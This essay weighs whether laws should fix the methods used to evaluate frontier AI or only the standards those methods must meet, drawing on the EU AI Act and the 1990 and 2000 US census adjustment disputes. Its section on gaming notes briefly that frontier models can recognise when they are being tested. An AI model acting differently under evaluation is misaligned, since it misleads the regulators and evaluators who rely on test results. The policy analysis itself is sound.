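# Should laws fix the methods used to evaluate frontier AI, or only the standards those methods must meet?

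## What it means for a law to fix a method or a standard

Governments have begun to require the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to test them for dangerous abilities. The usual name for such a test is an evaluation: a structured trial of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A legislature that wants one must decide how much of it to write into the law. Take the worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. An invented clause on that risk might run:

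> Before releasing a model, the developer shall ask it each of the 300 questions in the 2026 Laboratory Biology Test once, without giving it internet access. The developer shall not release a model that answers more than 60 percent correctly.

A clause on the same risk could also run:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall show through testing that the model does not materially raise an untrained person's chance of making a biological weapon. The testing shall be as thorough as a determined and well-funded misuser could manage.

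The 300-question clause contains a prescribed method, which is a procedure that the law names and requires regardless of how it compares with alternatives. The misuser clause states a standard, which specifies what an evaluation must establish or how good it must be and leaves the procedure open. A judge could quickly check whether a developer had asked the 300 questions, but the law would still require them after the answers had leaked into every model's training data. The misuser clause would not become outdated in that way, but nobody could apply it without first deciding what "materially" means. Engineers use "standard" in nearly the opposite sense. A technical standard is a document in which a body of experts sets down an agreed procedure, so it often prescribes a method.

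### The range of legal designs

Several designs lie between the two clauses. The table shows how the biology duty would read under each design, and the position of a developer who has found a better test.

| Design | How the clause might read | A developer with a better test |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | "Developers shall run Test X." | Must still run Test X |
| Equivalence route | "Developers shall run Test X, or a test that the regulator has approved as equally good." | Must prove its case and wait for approval |
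| Presumption of conformity | "Developers shall show that the risk is low. The regulator shall presume this of anyone who passes Test X." | May use the better test now, but must defend it |
| Bare standard | "Developers shall show that the risk is low." | May use the better test now, as everyone must defend their choice |
| Banned method | "Developers shall not rely on multiple-choice tests." | Depends on whether the better test is the banned one |

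The EU AI Act uses a presumption of compliance. Under *Article 40*, a general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard (a technical standard from an official European body) is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers, to the extent that it covers them. Under *Article 55*, developers of the riskiest models who follow neither such a standard nor an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". If every company's lawyers advise following the standard because it is safer, the method it names becomes compulsory in practice.

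A ban on a single method is hard to place on the range between fixing a method and fixing only a standard. It leaves every other method open, but it can do more harm than requiring a particular method if the banned one is the best available. Critics make that complaint about the US statute that bars statistical sampling, which estimates a whole population from a selected part, for one use of the census.

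### The parts of an evaluation that a law could fix

An AI evaluation has four parts: a set of tasks, a way of drawing out the model's ability, a way of scoring the results, and a threshold score that triggers a consequence. A law can fix any of them separately.

The task set is the easiest part of a method to write down and probably the quickest to become outdated. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists weaknesses of benchmarks (fixed public test sets), including that models train on the test data and that scores reach the ceiling, after which the test no longer distinguishes between models. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) report the view of Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, that a test is already obsolete if the top model scores 80 percent at launch. They suggest that frontier models should start between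 0.1 and 10 percent. A fixed set can also omit important abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Testers tend to probe such abilities with long practical tasks rather than questions, which is another reason for a legislature not to name a question set.

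Elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's full ability) is the hardest part to fix well. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that it can raise measured ability significantly and that the best technique differs from model to model, so a developer's own staff usually know most about it. El Filali and Bedar note that the spacing of text or a mismatched prompt format can shift a score by a large margin. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes that an evaluation that tries only a few such choices predicts real performance poorly. A law that prescribed one elicitation method would test some models near their full strength and others well below it. It could more safely set a minimum effort, as the misuser clause does.

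A computer can mark multiple-choice answers cheaply and identically every time, but a model that has merely adapted to the format may score higher than it should. Open-ended tasks are more realistic, but marking them requires either a human expert, who is slow and expensive, or a second AI model, whose biases affect the score.

How much risk the public should bear is a political question, so it seems natural for a legislature to set the threshold, but the threshold has no meaning apart from the other three parts. If better elicitation raises the same model's score on the biology test from 50 to 70 percent, the model goes from meeting a statutory limit of 60 to exceeding it, even though nobody has amended the law.

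### The levels at which a law can fix a method

The choice can be made at the level of a constitution, a statute, an agency rule, a technical standard, a code of practice or official guidance. Schuett and colleagues observe that the lower levels are normally more specific and that highly specific legislation is rare.

A constitution is the hardest kind of law to change. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Statutes can be changed faster, but not as fast as AI develops. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted them on 8 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Eight months is quick for a statute, and the companies that the Act regulates largely supported these amendments because they postponed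 some of the companies' duties.

Agency rules are, in theory, easier to revise than statutes. But in the United States an agency must normally publish a draft, take comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Procedure can become so burdensome that agencies cannot or will not update their rules, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls "ossification". Agencies can sometimes move faster. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock, describes how the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023 through an interim rule that took effect within a week.

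Their older example is a US export rule. In 1991 the government restricted exports of any computer with a theoretical speed above 195 million operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary machines became faster, it raised the limit six times, to 85,000 MTOPS by the end of 2000. Meanwhile, buyers had learned to link cheap unrestricted computers into clusters that were faster than most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. Yet the government kept the measure until 2006, having found it harder to replace than the limit was to raise. A law that provides for updating thresholds may likewise offer no way to replace the test those thresholds depend on.

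Technical standards take time because the committees that write them seek consensus. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one stated reason was to let companies have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. If the committees do not deliver, the Commission can adopt its own specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as the committees' standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

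Codes of practice and guidance are the quickest to rewrite and the easiest to undo. Ho and colleagues describe a March 2024 memo in which the White House budget office told federal agencies how to test the AI they use. The office replaced the memo in April 2025, after a change of president. Much of the testing regime survived, but only because the new officials chose to keep it.

The census cases use two more terms, apportionment and undercount. Apportionment is the division of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives among the states by population, after a count every ten years. Each state receives one seat, and the other 385 go one at a time to whichever state has the highest value of P/√(n(n+1)), where P is its population and n is the number of seats it already holds. With just 89 more residents in the 2020 count, New York would have kept a seat that it lost. The undercount is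 the share of the population that a census misses, net of people counted wrongly or twice. If census takers miss 50 of a town's 1,000 residents and record 20 others twice, the count is 970 and the net undercount is 3 percent. An undercount can move seats only if it differs between states, because the same percentage everywhere would shrink every P in proportion. It does differ, because census takers miss some groups, such as renters and young children, more often than others.

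### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the most developed argument for keeping methods out of AI law for now. They distinguish rules, such as a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Their category of rules is broader than prescribed methods. It includes a bare duty to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, even though that duty leaves the choice of test open.

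On their account, rules make it clear to companies what is required and are cheap to enforce. However, the drafters have to know in advance which behaviour reduces the risk, and have to keep the rules current. Companies may also respond by ticking boxes or looking for loopholes. A legislature can write a principle before anyone knows the right behaviour, and companies benefit under it from finding better safety measures. But principles create uncertainty, require expensive case-by-case enforcement and leave room for arbitrary decisions. Above all, they require a supervisor who can tell good compliance from bad.

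Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, described a similar trade-off in terms of cost. Rules cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply because their content is determined only after people have acted. Rules are therefore most worthwhile when many people face the same situation, as drivers do. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which favours standards.

Schuett and colleagues would make reporting duties specific at once, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They would keep evaluation duties abstract at every level, including in technical standards, because the science is young and the companies hold the knowledge of elicitation. Meanwhile, they want regulators to monitor developers closely, perhaps from desks in the developers' offices, and to build expertise urgently. As best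 practice emerges, they think rules should replace principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adopts this approach in its proposals for the UK.

The argument rests on seven stated assumptions, the most important of which is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since marking an exam is easier than setting the syllabus. But the same paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and a principle overseen by a weak regulator comes close to self-regulation. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* says that the technical and legal vocabularies of AI regulation often fail to match, which makes it hard for regulators to challenge a provider's self-assessment. Schuett and colleagues also concede that a company whose poor incentives would lead it to game a rule might equally abuse a principle.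 Regulation does not always move from principles to rules, either. In their own example, American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s.

They also wrongly cite car crash testing as a case where manufacturers meet broad objectives without following set test procedures. US federal rules leave the design of the car largely to the manufacturer, but they fix the crash test in detail, including the speed, the barrier and the build of the dummy. A law can be permissive about a product and strict about how to test it, and the two choices are also separate for AI.

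In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for shifting the focus from the content of rules to how they are made. She proposes, among other things, a regulatory market in which government-licensed private regulators compete to provide oversight.

### Four counts for judging a design

Legitimacy concerns who may choose the method and why others accept the result. Legislatures have the mandate to choose but rarely the expertise, and the reverse is true of developers. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies which build and sell AI are also leading designers of its evaluations, and that describing these tests in the language of standards gives them unearned authority. Proper technical standards come from agreement among recognised experts, but many AI evaluations do not. A method is also easier to accept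 if it is chosen before anyone knows whom it will favour.

Gaming means raising a test result without improving what the test is meant to measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI is unusually prone to gaming because benchmark scores feed back into development and frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The essay overstates the mechanism when it describes models adapting during a test, since a model's parameters normally stay fixed then and the feedback comes through later training. Its main point, that a score can drift away from real behaviour without any engineer intending it, still holds. A published, compulsory test gives developers the clearest target for gaming, but a law that sets only a standard lets them choose a test that flatters their model.

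Methodological progress depends on whether the law lets better methods replace worse ones and whether anyone has a reason to invent them. The same essay proposes a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still works. This would remove outdated tests, but it could leave a gap in testing if the review ran late.

Litigation risk is the chance that a court will overturn or delay an evaluation, or a decision based on one. Precise wording lowers this risk but can lock in a mistake. Winter and Bullock recount how Congress wrote a detailed royalty scheme for digital music recorders in 1992, but its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that its reading would gut the statute and applied the text anyway. Loose wording can make a law too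 broad. Prosecutors used the US law against computer access "without authorization" to charge people who had only broken a website's terms of service, until judges narrowed it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends including a statement of purpose in the text of any AI threshold likely to end up in court, but notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such statements work.

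## How the 1990 census left the choice of method to an official

The US Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" of the population every ten years and lets Congress decide how to carry it out. Congress has left most of that choice to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau. Under the Census Act, the Secretary takes the census "in such form and content as he may determine". The law for the 1990 count was therefore close to a bare standard, because it required a count and let one official choose the method. Another clause of the Act restricts sampling, but at the time the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on how far that restriction went.

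The dispute in 1990 was over whether to correct the count for the people it missed. The Census Bureau has estimates of the undercount for every census since 1940 from demographic analysis, which calculates the population from records by adding births and immigration, subtracting deaths and emigration, and using Medicare enrolment for people over 65. *What the Census Bureau's Coverage Evaluation Programs Tell Us About Differential Undercount* (Hogan and Robinson, 1993) estimates by this method that the census missed 5.4 percent of the population in 1940 and 1.8 percent in 1990. The undercount of Black residents also fell, from 8.4 to 5.7 percent, but the gap between them and everyone else widened from 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Demographic analysis produced only national figures, so it could not correct the count of a particular city. It also could not give separate figures for Hispanic,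 Asian or Native American residents, because the necessary decades of records do not exist for them. For those purposes the Bureau needed a survey.

### Estimating a population from two incomplete counts

The post-enumeration survey was a second, smaller count. The Bureau drew a random sample of 5,290 clusters of city blocks or their rural equivalents, made a new list of the housing in them, and interviewed the residents in the summer of 1990. Most of the interviewers had worked on the census, so the Bureau didn't send them to areas they had covered before. Staff then looked for each person in the census records for the same block and the blocks immediately around it. They also checked the census records in the sampled clusters for duplicates, invented people and people counted in the wrong place.

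The survey missed people too, so the Bureau could not simply treat it as the true count. Dual-system estimation gets round this by comparing the two lists. Let C be the number of people whom the census counted correctly, S the number in the survey, M the number in both, and N the unknown population. If the survey is a fair sample of everyone, the share of survey people who also appear in the census should equal the share of the whole population that the census found:

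M / S = C / N, and therefore N = (C × S) / M

Suppose a census counts 900 people in a town, a survey of the whole town counts 850, and 765 people appear in both. The census counted 765 of the 850 people in the survey, or 90 percent. If the 900 people it counted are also 90 percent of the town, the population is 1,000.

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the census | 765 | 135 | 900 |
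| Not in the census | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Nobody has observed the 15 people in neither count. The formula infers them, and the inference depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that staff match the records correctly. If they miss 15 true matches, perhaps because of garbled names or addresses, M falls to 750 and the estimate rises to 900 × 850 / 750 = 1,020. Missing 2 percent of the matches therefore adds 2 percent to the estimated population. That error is tolerable in this town, where the census missed 10 percent of residents. But in the United States in 1990 the whole undercount was about 2 percent, so a matching error of that size could have shown an undercount where none existed.

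The formula also assumes independence, meaning that appearing in the census does not change a person's chance of appearing in the survey. But someone who avoids census takers will probably avoid survey interviewers too. If the town really had 40 people in neither count, its population would be 1,025, but the three observed numbers would be the same and the estimate would still be 1,000. Statisticians call this error correlation bias. Wachter and Freedman (2000), in *The Fifth Cell*, estimated that 3 million people were missing from both the 1990 census and the adjusted counts.

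Finally, everyone in a group must have the same chance of being counted. Take a different town with 500 homeowners and 500 renters, where each count finds 90 percent of the owners and half of the renters. Each count contains 700 people, 530 appear in both, and the formula gives a total of about 925 instead of 1,000. Applied to owners and renters separately, the formula gives the correct 500 of each. The Bureau therefore divided the population into "poststrata" by age, sex, race, region, type of area and whether people owned or rented their homes. It used more than 1,000 of these groups at first and 357 in a later revision.

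It then used the groups again to extend the results from the sampled blocks to the rest of the country. If the Bureau estimated from the survey that the census had missed 5 percent of a group, it would scale up that group's count by the same factor wherever its members lived. One group was Asian and Pacific Islander men aged 65 or over who rented homes in Los Angeles or in central cities across five western states. The method assumed that the census had missed these men at the same rate in Honolulu as in Los Angeles.

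### The estimates and the computer error

The first results, released in the spring of 1991, showed a net undercount of 2.1 percent, or about 5.3 million people, compared with 4.7 million by demographic analysis, according to GAO's *1990 Census* (1991), testimony from the auditing office of Congress. The census had missed about 9.7 million people and wrongly included over 4 million others, errors that partly canceled out in the net figure. According to a Justice Department opinion reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, the Bureau acknowledged undercounts ranging from 1.7 percent of whites to 5.2 percent of Hispanics.

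In January 1992, Census Bureau researchers found that a computer error had spoiled some of the matching between the survey and the census. Correcting it lowered the estimated undercount by 0.4 percentage points. The researchers had been rechecking 108 blocks that had raised the estimate most, and fixing mistakes there lowered it by about another 0.1 points. Barbara Bryant, the Bureau's director at the time, recounts this in the Bureau's *Oral History—Barbara Everitt Bryant* (1993). The revised undercount was 1.6 percent, or about 4 million people, so measurement errors had accounted for more than a million of the people the census had supposedly missed.

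Hogan and Robinson give the revised figures by group. A minus sign means that the census counted too many people.

| Group | Renters (%) | Owners (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indians on reservations | n/a | n/a | 12.2 |
| Hispanic | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Black | 6.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 7.0 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 3.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Whole population | 4.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

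Renting mattered about as much as race. Some of the estimates are imprecise. The one for reservations has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 8 or 16 percent. The survey put the Black undercount at 4.4 percent, while demographic analysis put it at 5.7 percent. Correlation bias would lower the survey's figure, because the survey probably missed many of the same Black men aged 20 to 64 that the census did, a group whose undercount was 11.2 percent according to demographic analysis. Still, both methods found that the census missed Black residents far more often than others, even though the methods have different weaknesses.

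### Mosbacher's refusal

The Bureau's previous director had decided in 1987 to adjust the 1990 count, but the Commerce Department overruled him within months. New York City and other plaintiffs sued in November 1988. Under an agreement of July 1989, the department promised to run the survey, and the Secretary promised to decide again by 15 July 1991 with advice from eight experts, four from each side's list. The department also had to publish guidelines for the decision. According to the Census Bureau's *Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation* (2000), these guidelines favoured the existing method. The Secretary would presume the raw count more accurate unless the evidence showed the adjusted count to be better at national, state and local levels.

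Bryant, a survey researcher whom President George H. W. Bush had appointed, recommended adjustment. All but two members of the Bureau's internal committee also recommended it, but those two were in charge of the census. The outside panel split four to four, and every expert sided with the party that had picked them. The Secretary, Robert Mosbacher, declined to adjust on the last permitted day. Deseret News' *Mosbacher defends census decision* reports that he found the evidence "inconclusive and unconvincing".

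Mosbacher rejected adjustment mainly because he was not confident that it would improve distributive accuracy, the accuracy of each place's share of the population. He accepted that it might improve the national total, which he called numerical accuracy, but seats depend on each state's share. If the census missed 10 million people across the country and the government added all 10 million to one state, the total would be right but the shares would be badly wrong. He was particularly doubtful about small places, because the adjusted figures became less reliable as places got smaller. He also said adjustment would "abandon a two hundred year tradition of how we actually count people", and he feared that local politicians would do less to help with future counts if they expected a correction afterwards.

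Mosbacher also argued that the choice of adjustment method could be gamed, because small changes in the method could move House seats and an official could work out which seats before choosing among the variants. The Bureau's record supports him. For the 1980 census it had produced twelve sets of survey estimates under different assumptions and declared none the best. Hogan and Robinson show that the Black undercount exceeded the national rate by 2.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the set. But the same objection applies to a secretary who can accept or reject a single adjustment after seeing its results. Bryant says adjusting would have shifted two seats. Mosbacher served a Republican president, and the residents the census missed most often were Black and Hispanic people in cities, who tended to vote Democratic. The Democratic chairman of the House census subcommittee accused him of trying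 to "gerrymander on a national scale".

The evidence that Mosbacher acted for his party is thin. Bryant did not think he had. He had told her throughout to reach an independent view, and he let her explain her disagreement at his own press conference. The dispute also did not follow party lines neatly. Herb Kohl, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, opposed adjustment on technical grounds, though his state would also have lost a House seat to California, according to The Spokesman-Review's *High Court Won't Allow Census Adjustment*. The Democratic Clinton administration later defended Mosbacher's decision in court. But nobody on the losing side could check Mosbacher's motives, and he could not have dispelled the suspicion by reasoning more carefully.

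### Why the statisticians disagreed

Both camps knew that the census missed some groups more than others. They disagreed about whether the survey's errors were smaller than the errors it was supposed to correct.

Eugene Ericksen, a sociologist at Temple University who co-chaired the outside panel, and the statistician Joseph Kadane had supported adjustment since the disputes over the 1980 census. Ericksen thought ordinary census methods would inevitably undercount some groups more than others. On that view, leaving the count alone amounts to estimating that the undercount is the same in every group, which half a century of evidence contradicts. He also objected that the Commerce Department had set high standards for the survey while demanding nothing similar of other census operations, such as late efforts to find missed residents. In 1980 such programmes had an error rate of 16 percent and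 tended to find only the obvious omissions. Ericksen accepted that the more accurate the census was, the higher the standard of proof an adjustment should have to meet.

The leading critics, David Freedman and Kenneth Wachter of the University of California, Berkeley, started from much the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion. *Adjusting the U.S. Census of 1990*, a 1994 article by Freedman and co-authors, accepts that the techniques might be accurate enough to correct a large undercount but argues that adjusting for a small one could easily make the data worse.

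Splitting the survey among more than 1,000 groups left few people in many of them, so the raw estimates had large random errors. The Bureau smoothed them with a statistical model that moved each estimate towards the value predicted from the group's characteristics. Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1993) objected in *Adjusting the Census of 1990* that the results depended heavily on assumptions nobody had verified. They warned that even the margins of error could come from the model's assumptions instead of the data, and so be falsely reassuring.

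They also attacked the extension to unsampled places. In *Heterogeneity and Census Adjustment for the Intercensal Base*, Freedman and Wachter (1994) used 1990 census data to test the assumption of equal rates within each group, and found large differences from place to place. A correction that was right for a group on average could therefore be wrong for most of the towns where its members lived. Most of the debate had been about models, but the matching error had also given reason to doubt the survey's data. In *The 1991 Census Adjustment*, Leo Breiman (1994), another Berkeley statistician, went through over a thousand pages of the Bureau's evaluations to ask the more basic question of whether those data were good enough to support any estimate.

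The Bureau replied with a loss-function analysis, which adds up the expected errors of each set of figures across many areas to find the set with the smaller total. This requires first estimating the errors in the adjusted figures. Freedman and his co-authors thought the Bureau's assumptions at that step were quite unreasonable, and found that the analysis favoured the raw census under more realistic ones.

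After Mosbacher's decision, a new Bureau committee studied the question for 15 months. It concluded in late 1992 that the corrected adjustment made the population shares of states and of places with more than 100,000 people more accurate. It found no improvement for smaller places, but the Bureau could not show in later research that the raw count was better there either. So the critics' point about local variation holds up well, and it matters for drawing districts and distributing grants. It matters less for apportionment, which uses only state totals. The evidence on state totals came to lean towards adjustment, although it still depended on the kind of analysis that the critics rejected.

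The guidelines had made that distinction hard to act on. Because they required proof at every level for every use, weak evidence at one level was enough to rule out the adjusted figures for all uses. Separate tests of the figures for apportionment, districts and grants might have produced a different answer for each. Where the evidence was inconclusive, the presumption favored the original count. An equivalence route gives the same advantage to whatever method is already in place.

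### How the courts treated the decision

The plaintiffs returned to court, and in 1993 a federal district judge upheld Mosbacher's decision because it was not arbitrary, but said he would probably have ordered the adjustment if the choice had been his. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1994. It held that Mosbacher's decision affected the right to an equally counted vote, so the government had to prove that refusing to adjust was essential to a legitimate aim.

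The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government in *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996). Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress almost unlimited discretion over the census and that Congress had passed this discretion to the Secretary, so the Secretary's decision needed only a reasonable relationship to the goal of counting the population. Mosbacher could put distributive accuracy ahead of numerical accuracy because the Constitution does not rank numerical accuracy higher. He could also presume that the traditional method was best, since the adjustment would have been the first to base one state's apportionment on counts in other states. The Court called his conclusion about the evidence "a reasonable choice in an area where technical experts disagree". Bryant herself had told him that the best statisticians could disagree.

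The plaintiffs had pointed out that Mosbacher himself admitted he was no statistician. Rehnquist answered that the Court deferred to him because Congress had given him the decision, whatever his expertise. The Court therefore did not need to settle the technical dispute, and it made little attempt to. Rehnquist explained dual-system estimation with the example of a pumpkin patch. A quick count finds 10,000 pumpkins, 1,000 of them in one section. A careful recount of that section finds 1,100, so the whole patch holds about 11,000. The example involves no matching and treats the second count as exact, so it leaves out most of what the statisticians disputed.

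The Supreme Court left undecided whether the Constitution or the Census Act forbids this kind of adjustment, so it did not say that a secretary could have chosen to adjust the count. The government won the case, but the ruling came more than seven years after the first complaint.

### What discretion allowed and what it cost

If a statute had ordered the Census Bureau to adjust the 1990 count using its survey, the matching error would have gone into the apportionment six months before anyone discovered it. Because the law fixed no method, the Bureau could keep working on the survey after July 1991. It found the error, redrew the groups and published a better estimate. It could also use the adjusted figures where they were most reliable. In December 1993 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked for them to be used in its main employment survey, which mostly needs national and state figures. The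 other major household surveys that the Census Bureau ran for federal agencies then adopted them too.

Even under this flexible arrangement, the risk of litigation influenced the choice of method. Mosbacher had asked the Bureau to consider adjusting the population estimates it publishes between censuses, and Bryant had drafted a decision to do so. Government lawyers then warned her that local governments could challenge their figures one by one and that the Bureau would lose, because it could not prove the adjustment correct for any particular town. In January 1993 she decided against adjusting the estimates, for legal and policy reasons "more than statistical reasons".

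The greater damage was to legitimacy, and much of it came from the timing. By July 1991 everyone could compare two sets of numbers and see who gained. When the plaintiffs sued in 1988, they assumed the undercount was a problem of old, shrinking cities. The survey found it concentrated in fast-growing places with many immigrants, above all in California and Texas, and many of the plaintiffs came from states that adjustment would not have helped. Unlike them, Mosbacher chose after seeing whom each method favoured. A regulator who could choose among AI tests after seeing each developer's scores would be in the same position.

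Bryant concluded that the Bureau should never again produce both a raw count and an adjusted count. The Bureau planned the 2000 census around a single figure with the correction built in. The Supreme Court blocked that plan for apportionment in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999).

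## How a statute barred sampling from the 2000 census

The 1990 census cost more than any before it but was less accurate than the 1980 census, the first such decline since the Census Bureau began measuring the undercount in 1940. People had become harder to reach. The share of households that mailed back their forms fell from 78 percent in 1970 to 65 percent in 1990, when census takers visited some of the others as many as six times. The government's brief to the Supreme Court in *U.S. Dep't of Commerce v. U.S. House of Representatives* (Waxman, Hunger and colleagues, 1998) attributed the drop in mailed responses to second jobs, junk mail and mistrust of government, among other things.

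In 1991 Congress ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of how to get the most accurate count possible, including whether to use sampling. The Academy set up three panels, and all three recommended building a coverage survey like the 1990 one into the census itself. Two concluded that without such a survey the Bureau could not reduce the differences in undercount between groups to an acceptable level at an acceptable cost. One panel called it "fruitless to continue trying to count every last person" by traditional methods. The Supreme Court took its summary of this advice largely from a report to Congress in which the Bureau argued for the same approach.

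### The plan for 2000

The Bureau planned to send a form to every household and expected 67 percent to reply. Census takers would then visit a random sample of the homes that had not replied, and the Bureau would use the results to estimate who lived in the rest. It would sample and estimate separately in each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people with similar housing and living conditions. The sample size would vary so that the Bureau had direct information on at least 90 percent of the homes in every tract.

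The Supreme Court's opinion gives the example of a tract with 1,000 housing units. If 800 reply by mail, census takers visit 100 of the other 200. If only 400 reply, they visit 500 of the other 600. The middle row of the table applies the same rule to the national reply rate the Bureau expected.

| Units that reply by mail | Units visited | Units estimated | Share of non-repliers visited |
|---|---|---|---|
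| 800 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 670 | 230 | 100 | 70% |
| 400 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

This step appealed mainly because it saved money. An earlier version would have gone further, contacting only a quarter to a half of the households that did not reply. The Bureau expected that version to save $300 million to $600 million and to be more accurate than the 1990 census, according to *The Twenty-Second Decennial Census* (1994), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch.

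After the follow-up, the Bureau would survey about 750,000 housing units in 25,000 randomly chosen blocks, compared with about 174,000 households in the 1990 survey. It would then correct the totals group by group, using dual-system estimation as in 1990. The new plan defined these groups within each state, so no state's total would depend on undercount rates measured elsewhere. The 1990 groups had crossed state lines, and the resulting reliance on other states' rates was one of the reasons for keeping the traditional count in 1990.

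The Bureau forecast that a census using only traditional methods would have an error of at least 1.9 percent at every level from the nation down to the tract, and that its own plan would be substantially more accurate. The Bureau would also finish the correction before the legal deadline for state totals, so there would be only one set of figures. Nobody could compare an adjusted count with a raw one to see who gained, as people had in 1991. But the Bureau would also have no full count to fall back on if the correction went wrong, because census takers would not have visited the last 10 percent of homes.

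### Section 195 and its two readings

The first census law, in 1790, required census takers to swear to make "a just and perfect enumeration". From 1810 the law required them to ask their questions at every dwelling, and similar rules governed every census up to 1950. In 1957 the Commerce Department asked for permission to collect some information from only part of the population. It was already asking a sample of households detailed questions on matters such as housing. Congress responded with section 195 of the Census Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce "may, where he deems it appropriate" use sampling, "except for the determination of population for apportionment purposes".

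Congress dropped the requirement for personal visits in 1964, which let the Bureau take about 60 percent of the 1970 census by mail. In 1976 it rewrote section 195, keeping the exception for apportionment but changing "may" to "shall, if he considers it feasible". Congress also amended section 141, which orders a census every ten years, to let the Secretary take it in whatever form he chose, "including the use of sampling procedures and special surveys".

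Changing "may" to "shall" made the exception ambiguous. The sign "Except on Sundays, residents may park here" forbids parking on Sundays. The rule "Except on Sundays, staff shall wear a tie" lets staff choose whether to wear one on Sundays. If section 195 works like the parking sign, it forbids the Secretary to use sampling for apportionment. If it works like the tie rule, he has no duty to use sampling for apportionment, but section 141 allows it.

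In 1980 the Carter administration read the Census Act as a ban on sampling for apportionment. The Census Bureau announced that the Act "clearly" retained the traditional enumeration for that purpose, and the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court the same. Federal trial judges in New York, Detroit and Philadelphia disagreed, holding that the Act allowed statistical corrections to a headcount, although an appeals court later threw out the Detroit case for other reasons.

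In October 1994 the Office of Legal Counsel sided with those judges. It concluded that Congress had not wanted the ten-yearly count to rest on sampling alone, but had left the Bureau free to use sampling to improve it. The Office also approved the sampled follow-up. It argued that a law forbidding a feasible correction of a known racial undercount might be unconstitutional, so courts should avoid reading section 195 that way. It acknowledged the risk that a court would disagree, quoting an earlier Justice Department memo whose author could imagine a court "deciding that Section 195, on its face, prohibits statistical adjustment".

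The government's view before 1994 was somewhat less settled than the Supreme Court later suggested when it described that year as the one in which the government abandoned it. In September 1980, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the Act did not ban statistical adjustment, though other government lawyers argued the opposite in court that year. Robert Mosbacher, the Republican secretary who refused to adjust the 1990 count, acknowledged in his decision that most courts to consider the question had read section 195 as allowing an accurate adjustment. Still, the government's public position did change under a Democratic president, whose party stood to gain if the census found more of the people it usually missed.

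### The law that let opponents sue early

In 1997 the Republican Congress tried to remove the doubt. It passed an emergency disaster-relief bill that would also have barred the use of sampling "or any other statistical procedure" for apportionment. President Clinton vetoed the bill in June, saying that without sampling the census would cost more and be less accurate, especially for minorities.

That November the two sides agreed to leave the question to the courts. American courts normally hear a case only if a final decision has harmed the plaintiff or is about to, so opponents of sampling might have had to wait until the census was over. Section 209 of a spending law was meant to let them sue at once. According to *Sampling for Census 2000*, a Congressional Research Service legal overview, the section declared the Bureau's published plan a final decision. It allowed suits by any resident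 of a state whose representation or districts might change, by any member of Congress, and by either house. Three judges would hear each case, and appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court. The same law set up a bipartisan board to monitor the census. Clinton signed it but warned that Congress could not waive the Constitution's limits on who may sue.

Four counties and residents of 13 states sued on 12 February 1998, and the House of Representatives followed eight days later. Two district courts ruled against the sampling plan in August and September. The government's lawyers acknowledged in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Authority of the Bureau of the Census to Adjust Population Data* that both courts had rejected their reading of the statute. The Supreme Court decided the case on 25 January 1999, less than a year after the first complaint, whereas the dispute over the 1990 count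 had taken more than seven years.

The judges ruled before anyone had filled in a census form, so they did not know what count each method would produce. The uncertainty was still expensive, because the Bureau had to prepare for a census with sampling and a census without it. Congress had provided money only until June 1999, and the Bureau's acting director warned that by March 1999 "the train for census 2000 has to be on one track".

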